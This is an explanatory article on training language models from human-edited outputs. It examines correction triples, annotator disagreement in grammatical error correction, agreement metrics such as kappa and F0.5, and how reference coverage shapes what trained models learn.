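# What counts as the right correction when training language models on edited outputs

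## What a correction dataset records

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers train it further on examples and judgments from people. The best-known form of this feedback is the comparison, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Another is the correction, in which someone edits the model's answer, the draft, until it is fit to use. Users of writing assistants routinely make corrections, as do clinicians who sign off on machine-written notes, and some developers pay annotators to make them. All of these corrections can be used for training, but two competent people will often correct the same draft in different ways.

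Suppose a user wants one sentence asking the landlord to fix the kitchen tap, and the model drafts "Please fix the bathroom tap as soon as possible." One editor changes a single word and gets "Please fix the kitchen tap as soon as possible." Another writes "Could you please fix the kitchen tap this week?" The user could send either sentence. Which should a developer train the model towards?

### The record and its relatives

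Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, write a correction as a triple (x, y, y'). The context x is the prompt plus whatever else the model could see, such as the surrounding document or the user's calendar. The model's draft is y, and the edited output is y'. If the user changes nothing, then y' = y, which the paper calls an empty edit.

They also assume that the edit comes from an unknown probability distribution, q(y' | x, y). For any prompt and draft, a user or a pool of users might make different edits, and the record holds one draw from that distribution. The two tap sentences are two such draws, and a log would normally keep only one of them, depending on who was editing. The distribution depends on the draft as well as the prompt. If the model had named the right room in a rude sentence, the same editor would have left the room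 alone and softened the tone.

Two older kinds of record are similar to this one. A demonstration, (x, y'), is an answer that a person writes from scratch. A preference comparison, (x, y1, y2, choice), contains two outputs and a judgment of which is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors and collected demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and rankings of model outputs for 33,000.

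| Record | What it stores | In the tap example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | (x, y') | The prompt and a sentence someone wrote without seeing a draft |
| Preference comparison | (x, y1, y2, choice) | The prompt, two model sentences and a mark on the better one |
| Correction | (x, y, y') | The prompt, the "bathroom" sentence and one edited version of it |

A correction can serve as an imperfect demonstration or comparison. Without the draft, it resembles a demonstration, but the editor started from the model's wording and may have stopped well before reaching the best answer. It can also be treated as a comparison in which y' wins and y loses, although only one of the two outputs came from the model. Misra and colleagues train on the triple in both ways, and also use the size of the edit as a cost.

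Other fields use the same triple under other names. Translators call the work post-editing, and their triple is a source text, a machine translation and a corrected translation. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes training data in this form, with a stronger language model doing the editing. The developers keep a pair only if the revision scores higher than the draft on an automatic metric. *Aligner* (2024) uses question-answer-correction triples for safety training. Its annotators first wrote a harmless answer, then a correction that took both the original and the harmless answer into account.

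None of these records includes the editor's reasons. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, point out that people edit to suit their own preferences as well as to fix mistakes. In the second tap sentence, "kitchen" corrects an error and "Could you" makes the request polite. The words "this week" express a wish that appears nowhere in the prompt, and a model trained on many such edits might learn to make up deadlines. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which used partly synthetic edits of hospital discharge summaries, gives some support for this worry. It found that training on the edited outputs without filtering can lead a model to generate ungrounded content.

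### Measuring the size of an edit

The usual measure is the Levenshtein edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the edited output. Gao and colleagues count these edits in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Counting in whole words is easier to follow by hand.

Leave capitals and punctuation aside. The first editor replaced "bathroom" with "kitchen", one substitution, so the distance is 1. For the second editor the sum is longer:

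- insert "could" and "you": 2
- substitute "kitchen" for "bathroom": 1
- turn "as soon as possible" into "this week", with two substitutions and two deletions: 4

The distance is 7, for a draft of nine words.

Edit distance is a reasonable measure of effort, and Gao and colleagues use it that way, since their system aims to reduce the total editing a user has to do over a series of requests. But it is a poor measure of how bad the draft was, because it makes the same draft look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on who edited it. Both editors made the one substitution that fixed the only plain mistake, while the second editor's other six operations changed wording that many people would have left alone.

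### How a model learns from these records

Four training methods recur in this field, and a rough picture of each is enough for now.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on a prompt and a target text, making each successive token of the target more probable. With corrections, the target is the edited output y', so the model gets an example to imitate but nothing that shows what to avoid.

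A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Developers train it on comparisons between answers, so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates human judgment, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. InstructGPT's training used supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, in that order.

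*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a method, DPO, that trains a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model called the reference model.

Because DPO's objective is relative, it can lower the probability of both outputs, provided the rejected one falls further, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also warns that the chosen answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternative, not correct. Likewise, an edit y' may improve on y and still be wrong. Training recipes in 2026 have many more stages than InstructGPT's and use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, but they still include SFT, and DPO remains in wide use because it is simple.

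### Why so much of the evidence comes from grammar

Grammatical error correction (GEC) is the task of correcting errors in sentences, mostly those written by language learners. Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023) call the name something of a misnomer in their survey of the field, *Grammatical Error Correction*, because the task also covers spelling, word choice and even tense changes across sentences. In practice, the datasets define the task. In most of them, annotators make the smallest changes that make the text error-free while preserving its perceived meaning.

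GEC research is useful here because several people independently corrected every sentence in some of the test sets used for its public competitions. The most widely used of these sets, CoNLL-2014, consists of 50 essays by students who are non-native English speakers. Two experts corrected the essays, and eight further sets of annotations followed, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Grammar Error Correction* (2020). The test set of a later competition, BEA-2019, has five corrections for each of about 4,500 sentences. Researchers call these stored corrections references (no relation to the reference model in DPO). A log of user edits lacks multiple corrections of the same text because people normally edit an email once and send it.

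Multiple corrections of the same sentence are found mostly in test data. NUCLE, a standard training set of about 57,000 sentences, has one reference correction per sentence. A grammar model is therefore typically trained on only one of the possible corrections for each sentence, much as a chat model learning from user edits is trained on one edit of each draft.

Researchers score a system by comparing its edits with the reference edits. Suppose a learner writes "I like drive a bicycle" and the reference is "I like to ride a bicycle". A system that outputs "I like to drive the bicycle" has made one matching edit (adding "to"), missed one (changing "drive" to "ride") and made one that isn't in the reference (changing "a" to "the"). Precision is the share of the system's edits that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference edits that the system made. Both are one half in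 this example.

The usual summary score, F0.5, combines precision P and recall R as 1.25PR / (0.25P + R), which gives precision twice the weight of recall. On a test with ten reference edits, one system might make 5 edits, 4 of which match, so P is 0.8, R is 0.4 and F0.5 is 0.67. Another might make 20 edits, 8 of which match, so P is 0.4, R is 0.8 and F0.5 is 0.44. The two systems would tie if precision and recall had equal weight. Bryant and colleagues explain that the field generally cares more about precision than about catching every error.

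In the landlord's tap example, the second editor's sentence can be counted as three edits: the polite opening, the room and the deadline. If the stored reference is the one-word correction and a model produces the longer one, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F0.5 is 0.38. If the reference is the longer correction and the model changes only the room, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F0.5 is 0.71. The shorter correction scores nearly twice as high, even though the two sentences differ by the same amount in both cases.

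F0.5 is still the standard measure, and it still depends on the stored reference. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,730 corrections in which a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from the reference. Two language models evaluated the corrections, with human experts deciding where the models disagreed, and 73.76% were rated as good as the reference or better. Fine-tuning had raised GPT-4o's F0.5 on BEA-2019 development data from 0.46 to 0.66. Some of that gain may well come from learning how these particular annotators like to correct rather than from learning more grammar.

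### Where grammar is a poor guide to chat answers

The rule that a correction must keep the writer's meaning fails when the draft is false. An editor who finds a wrong drug dose in a chat answer has to change what the answer claims. Epifano (2026) tested a similar case in *Correct, Don't Delete*, using training data that contained harmful medical advice. Replacing some of the bad answers with correct ones reduced the trained model's misbehaviour on unrelated questions, while rewording bad answers without changing their advice had no clear benefit.

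The standard is also wider than correct grammar. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model to help the user with the task, to be honest by not fabricating or misleading, and to avoid causing harm. An edit can serve one of these aims but undermine another, for instance by cutting a risky detail that the user needed. Grammar corrections can be uncertain too. Bryant and colleagues note that "dreamed" may need correcting to "dreamt" for a British reader but not for an American one, and that "I like the ice cream" is an error only if the writer meant ice cream in general. Knowing the dialect and what the writer meant usually settles those questions, but no amount of knowledge settles whether one poem about a goldfish is better than another, to borrow Lambert's example.

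The preference for precision also does not obviously carry over to other tasks. A cautious grammar system makes sense because a needless correction can mislead a language learner. In a medical answer, an uncorrected error may do far more damage than a few unnecessary changes.

There is less direct evidence on chat-style answers, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators mark the passages they liked or disliked in long model answers and choose the better answer of each pair. On the 100 items that all four annotated, agreement about the better answer was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement about the exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues do not interpret this as outright conflict, because annotators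 did not have to mark every flaw and might well have endorsed each other's marks.

Findings that grammar annotators differ therefore apply to chat editing better than findings that they agree. If people with such a narrow task still produce many acceptable corrections of one sentence, people who edit chat answers are unlikely to produce fewer. Agreement among grammar annotators, however, is weak evidence that editors would agree on what makes an answer helpful or honest.

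## Where annotators disagree when they correct the same text

Annotators who correct the same sentence differently may disagree about whether it contains an error, which words the error covers, or what should replace them. Suppose a learner writes "They have went home." One annotator changes "went" to "gone". Another changes "have went" to "have gone", which produces the same sentence, so the two disagree only about which words the error covers. A third deletes "have" to get "They went home", a different repair of the same mistake. A fourth, reading quickly, leaves the sentence alone.

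In grammar correction, the easiest disagreement to remove is about how much text to mark. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of Learner English* (Dahlmeier, Ng and Wu, 2013) describes a pilot study for the NUCLE training set in which three English instructors corrected 96 student essays, two working independently on each. Before comparing the corrections, the researchers trimmed unchanged words from the edges of each marked span. If one instructor changed "have went" to "have gone" and the other changed only "went" to "gone", the two corrections would then match. Extent is harder to settle in longer texts, as CH-Wang and colleagues found with marked passages in chat answers.

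Trimming doesn't help with the other two disagreements. One learner in the pilot study wrote "This phenomenon opposes the real." Both instructors changed "real" to "reality", but only one deleted "the", so they disagreed on whether "the" was an error.

### Ten annotators and fifty essays

In *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) collected ten corrections of each of the 50 essays in the CoNLL-2014 test set to find out how large such differences can get. The essays, written by 25 students in Singapore, discuss genetic testing and social media and total roughly 30,000 words. The ten annotators, all native speakers of British English, were the two official CoNLL-2014 annotators, Bryant, and seven freelancers. Each marked the smallest faulty piece of text, typed a correction and chose one of 28 error categories. The freelancers received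 feedback on their first two essays, but Bryant and Ng mostly avoided telling them what to count as an error, to preserve individual habits. A project with stricter guidelines would probably find less disagreement.

The annotator who edited least made 2,391 edits, about one for every 13 words, and the one who edited most made 5,560, about one for every 5.

An annotator who makes more corrections than another is not necessarily stricter overall, because people can be strict about one kind of fault and relaxed about another. The heaviest editor corrected the form of a pronoun 431 times, while two others did so 18 times each. But the heaviest editor made only 227 corrections of spelling, punctuation and capitals, the fewest of all ten annotators, while another made 780.

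Bryant and Ng print all ten of the annotators' versions of one learner's sentence. The learner began "To put it in the nutshell" and argued that people "should have the obligation to tell their relatives about the genetic testing result". The versions differ in four places.

| Learner's wording | After correction, with the number of annotators |
|---|---|
| To put it in the nutshell | To put it in a nutshell (6), In a nutshell (2), In summary (1), unchanged (1) |
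| have the obligation | unchanged (4), be obligated (3), have an obligation (2), be obliged (1) |
| the, before "genetic" | unchanged (8), their (2) |
| testing result | unchanged (5), test results (3), test result (1), testing results (1) |

No two of the ten finished sentences are the same, but the differences can be small. The choices in the table can combine in 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 128 ways, so annotators can agree on most of them and still produce different sentences. Two of the annotators differ only in that one wrote "be obligated" where the other kept "have the obligation".

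The disagreements are of different kinds. Half the annotators saw nothing wrong with "testing result", and the other half disagreed about whether one word or both needed changing. Whoever left "the nutshell" in place may tolerate the odd idiom or may have missed it. Bryant and Ng mention both possibilities, and the corrected text doesn't show which is right.

A poster by Bryant and Ng on the same study adds a second sentence, in which a learner wrote that social media "has been playing a vital important role". Ten annotators produced nine different versions, including "a vitally important role", "a vital role" and "an important role". The one who changed nothing was an official CoNLL-2014 annotator, so a system scored against that annotator's reference would get no credit for correcting the phrase.

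Bryant and Ng then scored the annotators as if they were grammar systems. They used one annotator's corrections as the reference, scored the other nine annotators against them, and repeated this with each annotator as the reference. The mean F0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 45.91. Next they increased the number of references to as many as nine, scoring each sentence against whichever reference matched it best. The mean rose to 56.68 with two references and 72.58 with nine. The gain shrank from almost 11 points for the second reference to only 1 for the ninth, though much of a tenth person's work still didn't match any of the other nine people's corrections.

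They treat 72.58 as an upper bound on human performance and suggest reporting a system's score as a share of it. The best system of 2014 scored 53.47 against nine references, or 74% of the human figure. Such ratios are fairer than raw scores, but 72.58 measures how closely people's corrections match on average, not how well anyone can correct. Syvokon and Nahorna (2021), in *UA-GEC*, report that the best score on CoNLL-2014, which has two official references, had reached 66.5 by 2020. A human annotator averages only 56.68 against two references. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the human one averages over all pairs of annotators. But a system can outscore people without correcting English better than they do, either by learning the official annotators' habits or by making only the safest edits.

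How much annotators agree also depends on the type of error. Against nine references, corrections to noun number and subject-verb agreement both scored just under 90, while corrections to linking words, word order and word choice scored lowest. Bryant and Ng attribute this to the number of possible corrections, since a missing "-s" can only be added or not, whereas an awkward phrase can be replaced in many ways.

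### Why kappa counts valid alternatives as disagreement

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e))

Here Pr(a) is the observed rate of agreement and Pr(e) is the rate expected by chance.

"This phenomenon opposes the real." has six tokens, counting the full stop. One instructor marked two of them as wrong and the other marked one. They agreed on five of the six, so the observed agreement, Pr(a), is 0.83. If they had marked tokens at random at those rates, both would mark a token with probability 2/6 × 1/6, and both would leave it alone with probability 4/6 × 5/6. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of these, 0.61, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.57.

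Over all 96 essays, Dahlmeier and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.39 for the instructors' agreement on whether a token was wrong. Where both instructors had marked a token, kappa was 0.55 for the type of error and 0.48 for the type and the correction together. The instructors agreed less on whether a word was wrong than on how to classify and correct it.

Kappa makes sense where each item has one right answer, as when annotators label words as nouns or verbs, but an error can have more than one right correction. If one annotator changes "The dog bark." to "The dogs bark." and another changes it to "The dog barks.", both have fixed the mistake. But the first marked "dog" and the second marked "bark", so they agree on only two of the four tokens (counting the period). Observed agreement is 0.5 and chance agreement is 0.625, which gives a kappa of −0.33, lower than expected from random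 marking.

Annotators' corrections can also differ when they mark the same words. An exact comparison counts "be obliged" and "be obligated" as a mismatch, just as it would a right correction and a wrong one. Bryant and Ng cite an experiment in which Tetreault and Chodorow deleted one preposition from each of 200 well-formed sentences and had two native speakers fill the gaps. The speakers didn't have to decide where the error was or how many words it covered, yet kappa was only 0.7, and many of the mismatched answers were acceptable alternatives.

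Bryant and Ng conclude that agreement statistics of this kind are a poor way to evaluate correction data. A low kappa could come from careless annotators or from a sentence with many good corrections. They may go slightly too far in describing all ten nutshell sentences as valid, since nine of the ten annotators evidently thought "the nutshell" needed fixing, so some of the disagreement is real.

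### Asking a second reader

Rozovskaya and Roth (2010) had already tested agreement more directly in *Annotating ESL Errors*. Three annotators corrected sentences by learners of English. The researchers then mixed 100 of each annotator's corrected sentences with new ones and gave them to the other two annotators to correct as usual. Second-pass acceptance is the share of corrected sentences that the second annotator leaves unchanged. An annotator who would have written "be obliged" can leave "be obligated" unchanged, so a valid alternative no longer has to count as a disagreement.

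Other teams applied the method to Russian (Rozovskaya and Roth, *Grammar Error Correction in Morphologically Rich Languages*, 2019), Ukrainian (Syvokon and Nahorna), and Czech (Náplava, Straka and colleagues, *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus*, 2022).

| Language | Second readers | Sentences left unchanged | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 37% to 83% | 63% |
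| Russian | 2 | 68.5% and 91.5% | 80% |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 64% and 75% | 69.5% |
| Czech | 3 | 57.5% to 98% | 83% |

The means shouldn't be used to rank the languages, because the texts, instructions and readers all differed. A sentence that needed no correction is also likely to pass, so a corpus with fewer errors will tend to look better.

Differences between annotators working in the same language are more informative. In the English study, the most lenient annotator accepted 79% and 83% of the sentences corrected by the other two, while the strictest accepted only 37% and 47%. The others accepted the lenient annotator's corrections least often (37% and 59%) and the strict annotator's most often (79% and 73%). Different thresholds for what is acceptable would produce this pattern, because someone who tolerates an awkward phrase leaves it in their own corrections and accepts it in other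 people's.

The Czech figures look similar. The strictest of the three second readers accepted between 57.5% and 88% of each colleague's sentences, but the other two accepted 96% and 98% of the strict reader's. A low acceptance rate may therefore just reflect the second annotator's lower tolerance for odd phrasing, rather than mistakes by the first. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes the same thing among people checking paraphrases written by a language model. The two Serbian checkers differed mainly on whether a borderline paraphrase deserved a small fix, not on whether it kept the meaning.

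A further weakness of the method is that a second annotator may accept text they would never have written. *ErAConD* (Yuan, Pham and colleagues, 2021) used both kinds of measure on two people correcting learners' messages to a chatbot. Each left about 96% of the other's corrected sentences unchanged. But scoring one annotator's edits against the other's gave an F0.5 of only 0.37 or 0.47, depending on whose edits served as the reference. The two annotators made 59 edits in common, while 109 came from one alone and 57 from the other alone. The 96% is partly a result of selection, because they had trained together on 26 conversations and discussed their differences, and the researchers let them continue only once second-pass acceptance was high enough. Even so, two people can make mostly different edits and still accept each other's work.

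Acceptance is the better measure for a developer who wants to know whether a correction is fit to use. It doesn't show what another editor would have done, and it doesn't reliably catch changes of meaning, because a second reader who works from the corrected sentence and its surroundings may not know what the original said. In the landlord example from the previous section, "Could you please fix the bathroom tap this week?" seems fine to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

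### Professional editors and whole documents

Published papers have fewer plain errors than learners' essays, which leaves more to the editor's discretion. In *Towards Automated Document Revision*, Mita, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2024) present TETRA, a dataset for which they hired three professional editors to independently revise the abstracts and introductions of 64 papers on language processing. In a sample of 16 papers, 57% of the edits went beyond grammar and fluency to matters such as clarity, style and redundancy.

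The researchers found that agreement on what to change, meaning how often the editors' marked passages overlapped, averaged 0.32. Where at least two editors had marked overlapping passages, agreement on how to change them averaged 0.83.

The figure of 0.83 records how often two editors gave their edits the same type, such as "clarity" or "grammar". If one editor wrote "be obliged" and another "be obligated", and both labelled the edit as word choice, they would count as agreeing. The figure is therefore compatible with the nutshell sentence, where annotators often saw the same fault but corrected it differently. The agreement is still high, since random labelling with seven broad types, used at the rates found in the sample, would match only about 17% of the time. The editors largely agreed about the kind of problem, but TETRA's agreement figures don't show whether they would have chosen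 the same words.

In the NUCLE pilot, as in TETRA, agreement was lower on where to edit than on how. The instructors' kappa was 0.39 on whether a word was wrong and 0.48 on the correction once both had marked it, although kappa and TETRA's overlap rates are not on the same scale. This suggests that document revision and grammatical error correction differ in degree, whereas Mita and colleagues regard low agreement on where to edit as a feature that distinguishes revision. Both studies measured agreement on corrections only where two people had independently seen a problem, and those are likely to be the clearest cases.

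Editors have more choice about what to change when a text is already polished. An introduction may have dozens of sentences that could be a little better, and no editor improves them all, so one editor may well leave alone a passage that a colleague would have rewritten. This matters for logs of edited chat answers because a model trained on the edited output also learns to reproduce everything the user didn't change.

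### Sorting disagreements before training

A developer who has two corrections of each draft and wants to clean the data can use kappa and F0.5 to measure how far apart the corrections are. But the developer also needs to know why they differ, and the best way to find out is to ask the annotators.

When only one annotator changed something, the other should see the change together with the original and the prompt. If they say they missed the problem, the disagreement was an oversight. If they say the original was fine, the two have different thresholds. When both made a change, each should judge whether the other's version is acceptable. If both accept, the versions are different but valid choices. If either objects, a correction is wrong or the annotators read the writer's meaning differently, and a third person should look at it.

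*The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (2013) describes a competition in which teams could propose alternative corrections, which were judged by the annotator who had made the reference. Scores rose most for the teams that submitted proposals. A developer should therefore choose disputed cases for review at random, rather than let anyone with a stake in the result pick them.

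Asking annotators to accept or reject a version is also safer than asking them to classify the reason for a change. For *ArabiGEE* (2026), a dataset of explanations for Arabic corrections, two annotators labelled 1,000 word pairs whose corrections had already been decided. They explained 28% of the pairs differently, but settled these cases by reviewing them together.

If one annotator fixed an error and the other admits to missing it, the fix belongs in both versions. A draft that nobody has time to repair can be dropped. A second proofreading will catch many such errors with modest effort. In the Ukrainian corpus, annotators made about 7 corrections per 100 words on the first pass and between 1 and 3 on the second, though some of the later corrections were probably matters of taste.

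Disagreements are harder to handle when annotators have different thresholds for what counts as a fault, because neither has made a mistake. A majority vote would adopt the most common threshold without anyone having chosen it. If the developer mixes the data without resolving the disagreement, the same phrase will be changed in one training example and kept in another, with nothing in the prompt to explain the difference. It is better to decide what should count as a fault, write that into the instructions, and have annotators redo the affected cases. If two standards are both worth keeping, the developer can record who made each edit.

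Discussion seems to help annotators agree. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines between batches, and their exact agreement on error labels rose from 63% to 76% over three batches. This was a small pilot, and it measured agreement on labels, not corrections. Excluding the annotators who edit the most and the least is a poor substitute for discussion, because the annotator who made the most edits in Bryant and Ng's study also made the fewest corrections to spelling and punctuation.

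Valid alternative corrections should stay in the data. Developers often clean annotations by keeping only the items on which people agree. Here, that would remove the nutshell sentence, because no two of its corrections match, but keep most sentences with a missing "-s". The training set would shift towards errors with a single obvious correction, and the model would get little practice with awkward phrasing, where users may need the most help. For the same reason, developers who build preference pairs should not mark one valid correction as worse than another.

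An ordinary log of user edits has only one correction for each text, so it can't be used to measure disagreement, but a developer can commission second corrections for a sample and estimate how common each kind of disagreement is. The sample may not have to be large. Bryant and Ng found much the same overall pattern in 10 essays as in 50, though two of the three systems they tested swapped ranks. Chat answers vary more than student essays, so they would probably need a larger sample. Second corrections won't settle every case. For example, if a user adds "this week" to a message to the landlord, a second editor can judge whether the sentence reads well, but only the user knows whether the deadline was real.

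## How many valid corrections one text has

Suppose a learner writes "I have interest to learn Spanish." In a large group of annotators, 40% might change it to "I am interested in learning Spanish", 35% to "I have an interest in learning Spanish" and 25% to "I would like to learn Spanish". All three are valid. Together with their shares, they form the sentence's distribution of valid corrections, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would write each valid correction.

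A test set stores only a few draws from this distribution. The coverage of a set of references is the probability that another valid correction, drawn from the same distribution, is among them. If the only reference is "I am interested in learning Spanish", coverage is 0.40. If the only reference is one random annotator's correction, coverage is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345 on average. Adding a second annotator's reference raises the average to 0.57, so a valid correction would still match neither reference about 43% of the time.

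### Fifty corrections of each sentence

Real sentences tend to have far more than three valid corrections. To estimate how many, Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the CoNLL-2014 test essays. They paid crowdworkers, all native speakers in the United States, for 50 corrections of each sentence and told them to correct only where necessary and not for style. They chose short sentences because the number of possible corrections multiplies when a sentence has several independent errors.

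One learner's sentence, "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease," received some of the most varied corrections in the set. Its 50 corrections included 44 different sentences. The most common, which ended "the same possibilities of having such a disease", appeared only four times. Other workers wrote "the same risk of having the disease" or rewrote the whole sentence as "Relatives may also be more prone to similar diseases".

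A sample of 50 corrections can contain at most 50 different ones, so Choshen and Abend used UnseenEst, a statistical method first used to estimate how many variants of a gene exist, including undiscovered ones. The method relies on how often the observed items recur. If most corrections appear only once among the 50, many more probably haven't appeared at all.

| Probability of the correction | Mean number per sentence | Combined share of the distribution |
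|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| At least 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| At least 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| Any | 1,351.24 | 100% |

A typical sentence therefore has one or two popular corrections and a very long tail of rare ones. Nearly 1,300 corrections make up the last 25% of the distribution, so on average about one annotator in 5,000 would write each one. The total of 1,351 is the least certain figure in the table because it is mostly extrapolated from 50 samples per sentence. The shares of the popular corrections are much more reliable because workers wrote those corrections repeatedly.

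Choshen and Abend asked three further annotators to judge whether the collected corrections were valid, and found that how often a correction occurred made little difference. Even the rarest were valid 78% of the time. At that rate, over a thousand of the 1,351 would be valid, although nobody could check the corrections that no worker had written. Workers also wrote some invalid corrections. For example, one of the 50 versions of the disease sentence contains the words "may have be prone to".

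Looser tasks have an even longer tail of rare variants. Choshen and Abend also collected 2,500 simplifications of 47 sentences, in which workers made each sentence easier to read without losing information. They estimated 2,636 variants per sentence. Versions that at least one person in ten would write made up 2% of the distribution, compared with 37% for grammar correction.

Editing a chat answer probably allows at least as much freedom as simplifying a sentence, and the text is longer. Suppose a set of references covers half the valid versions of each sentence in a ten-sentence answer, and editors treat each sentence independently. The chance that a valid edit matches a reference on every sentence is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so requiring an exact match on the whole answer would reject almost every valid edit.

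### What a perfect corrector scores

Choshen and Abend used their estimates to score an imaginary corrector that is always right and chooses among valid corrections as people do. Even with 20 references per sentence, its output would exactly match one of them only about half the time. Adding another reference would raise that match rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

F0.5 gives partial credit for matching edits, but the perfect corrector still scores only 0.42 out of 1 with two references, as in the official CoNLL-2014 data. Two of the best systems of 2016 scored higher. Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged 0.57 against two references, perhaps because they marked the smallest faulty piece of text while the crowdworkers retyped whole sentences.

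Choshen and Abend object to Bryant and Ng's proposal to report a system's score as a share of the human score, because low coverage of valid corrections doesn't lower every system's score by the same factor. A system that only adds missing plural endings loses very little, while one that also repairs awkward phrases loses credit for many good repairs. Dividing both scores by the same number still leaves the first system ahead.

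### When leaving an error alone pays

Suppose a system has found a phrase that is probably wrong and must decide whether to change it. Three probabilities matter:

- p_detect, the probability that the phrase really is an error
- p_correct, the probability that it is an error and the system's best change corrects it validly
- p_coverage, the probability that a valid correction is among the references

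If the system leaves the phrase alone, its output matches the references when the phrase was fine all along, which has probability 1 − p_detect. If it makes the change, the change must be valid and must also appear in a reference, which has probability p_correct × p_coverage. The system therefore scores better by doing nothing whenever

p_correct × p_coverage < 1 − p_detect

If a system is 80% sure it has found an error and has a 60% chance of fixing it, leaving the phrase alone earns 0.2 on average. At a coverage of 0.3, making the change earns 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the system should leave the phrase alone. At a coverage of 0.6, the change earns 0.36 and is worth making. The better choice switches at a coverage of one third, even though the sentence and the system's ability stay the same. Coverage doesn't matter to the learner, who gets a good sentence 60% of the time if the system makes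 the change and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

Scores that emphasise precision, such as F0.5, increase the incentive to leave text unchanged. Choshen and Abend represent this with a penalty α for each change that doesn't match. At a coverage of 0.6, the change is worth 0.36 − 0.64α, and a penalty of 0.25 is enough to cancel its advantage.

The condition doesn't account for references that keep a real error. One of Bryant and Ng's ten annotators left "To put it in the nutshell" unchanged. If a scorer uses whichever reference fits best, a system that also left the phrase unchanged would get full credit. Collecting more references raises the chance of matching a good correction, but also the chance that an annotator overlooked the error.

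The systems of the time behaved as the condition predicts. In the reference Choshen and Abend examined, 36 sentences had six changed words, but no system changed six words in more than five sentences. The systems made 96% as many corrections to noun number as the references contained, but only 15% as many to the choice of verb. These counts include every attempt, right or wrong, so missing references can't have distorted them directly. Still, choosing a better verb is harder than adding an "-s", and the systems might have avoided it under any scoring rule.

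Choshen and Abend also tried to isolate the effect of coverage. They took one system's 100 best candidates for each sentence and selected the one that scored highest against the references. As they added references, the selected candidates changed more words. This supports the explanation, although selecting among finished outputs is only a stand-in for training on more references.

Language models often change too much, but developers bring back the incentive to change too little when they tune models towards stored references. Labib and colleagues report that their fine-tuned GPT-4o corrected 81% of noun-number errors but only 41% of wrongly chosen nouns. They conclude that language models struggle with decisions about meaning. Some of the gap between the two rates could equally come from references that omit valid corrections, because the test counted a good noun as a failure if the reference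 had a different one.

### Matching one correction or learning all of them

The effect of low coverage on a trained model depends on the training signal. For example, a developer might use reinforcement learning on the earlier Spanish sentence, with its valid corrections at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The reward is 1 when the model reproduces the stored reference, which came from one random annotator, and 0 otherwise.

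A model that always writes "I am interested in learning Spanish" gets an average reward of 0.40. A model that writes each of the three corrections as often as annotators do gets 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. Shifting probability from a less common correction to the most common one always increases the average reward, so the model maximizes its reward by never writing the other two.

In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each correction a probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it. The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. For the three corrections, a model that matches the shares has an average loss of 1.08. A model that puts 0.98 on the most common correction and 0.01 on each of the others has an average loss of 2.77, because 60% of the targets are corrections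 to which it gives a probability of only 0.01. In practice most sentences have one reference, so the model must learn the shares from similar phrases across many sentences.

The difference matters most when the most common version is the uncorrected draft. In the nutshell sentence, four of the ten annotators kept "have the obligation" and no more than three made the same change, so a model trained to match one random reference would learn to leave the phrase alone. A model trained by likelihood on many such cases would learn to give most of its probability to changing the phrase, spread over several different changes. But if the developer then always used the model's most probable output, the phrase would still stay unchanged.

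Learning the whole distribution isn't always better, because a likelihood-trained model also learns to miss errors as often as the annotators did. A writing tool that shows one suggestion can reasonably give the most common valid correction every time. Variety matters more when users want to choose among suggestions, or when only some of them would ever write "I would like to".

A developer could instead reward every valid correction equally, if a reliable check exists. Each of the three Spanish corrections would then earn 1, and a model would average 1 however it mixed them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the objective depends on the total probability of correct outputs and not on how the model divides it among them. Putting all the probability on one correct output is therefore among the best solutions, as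 *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves.

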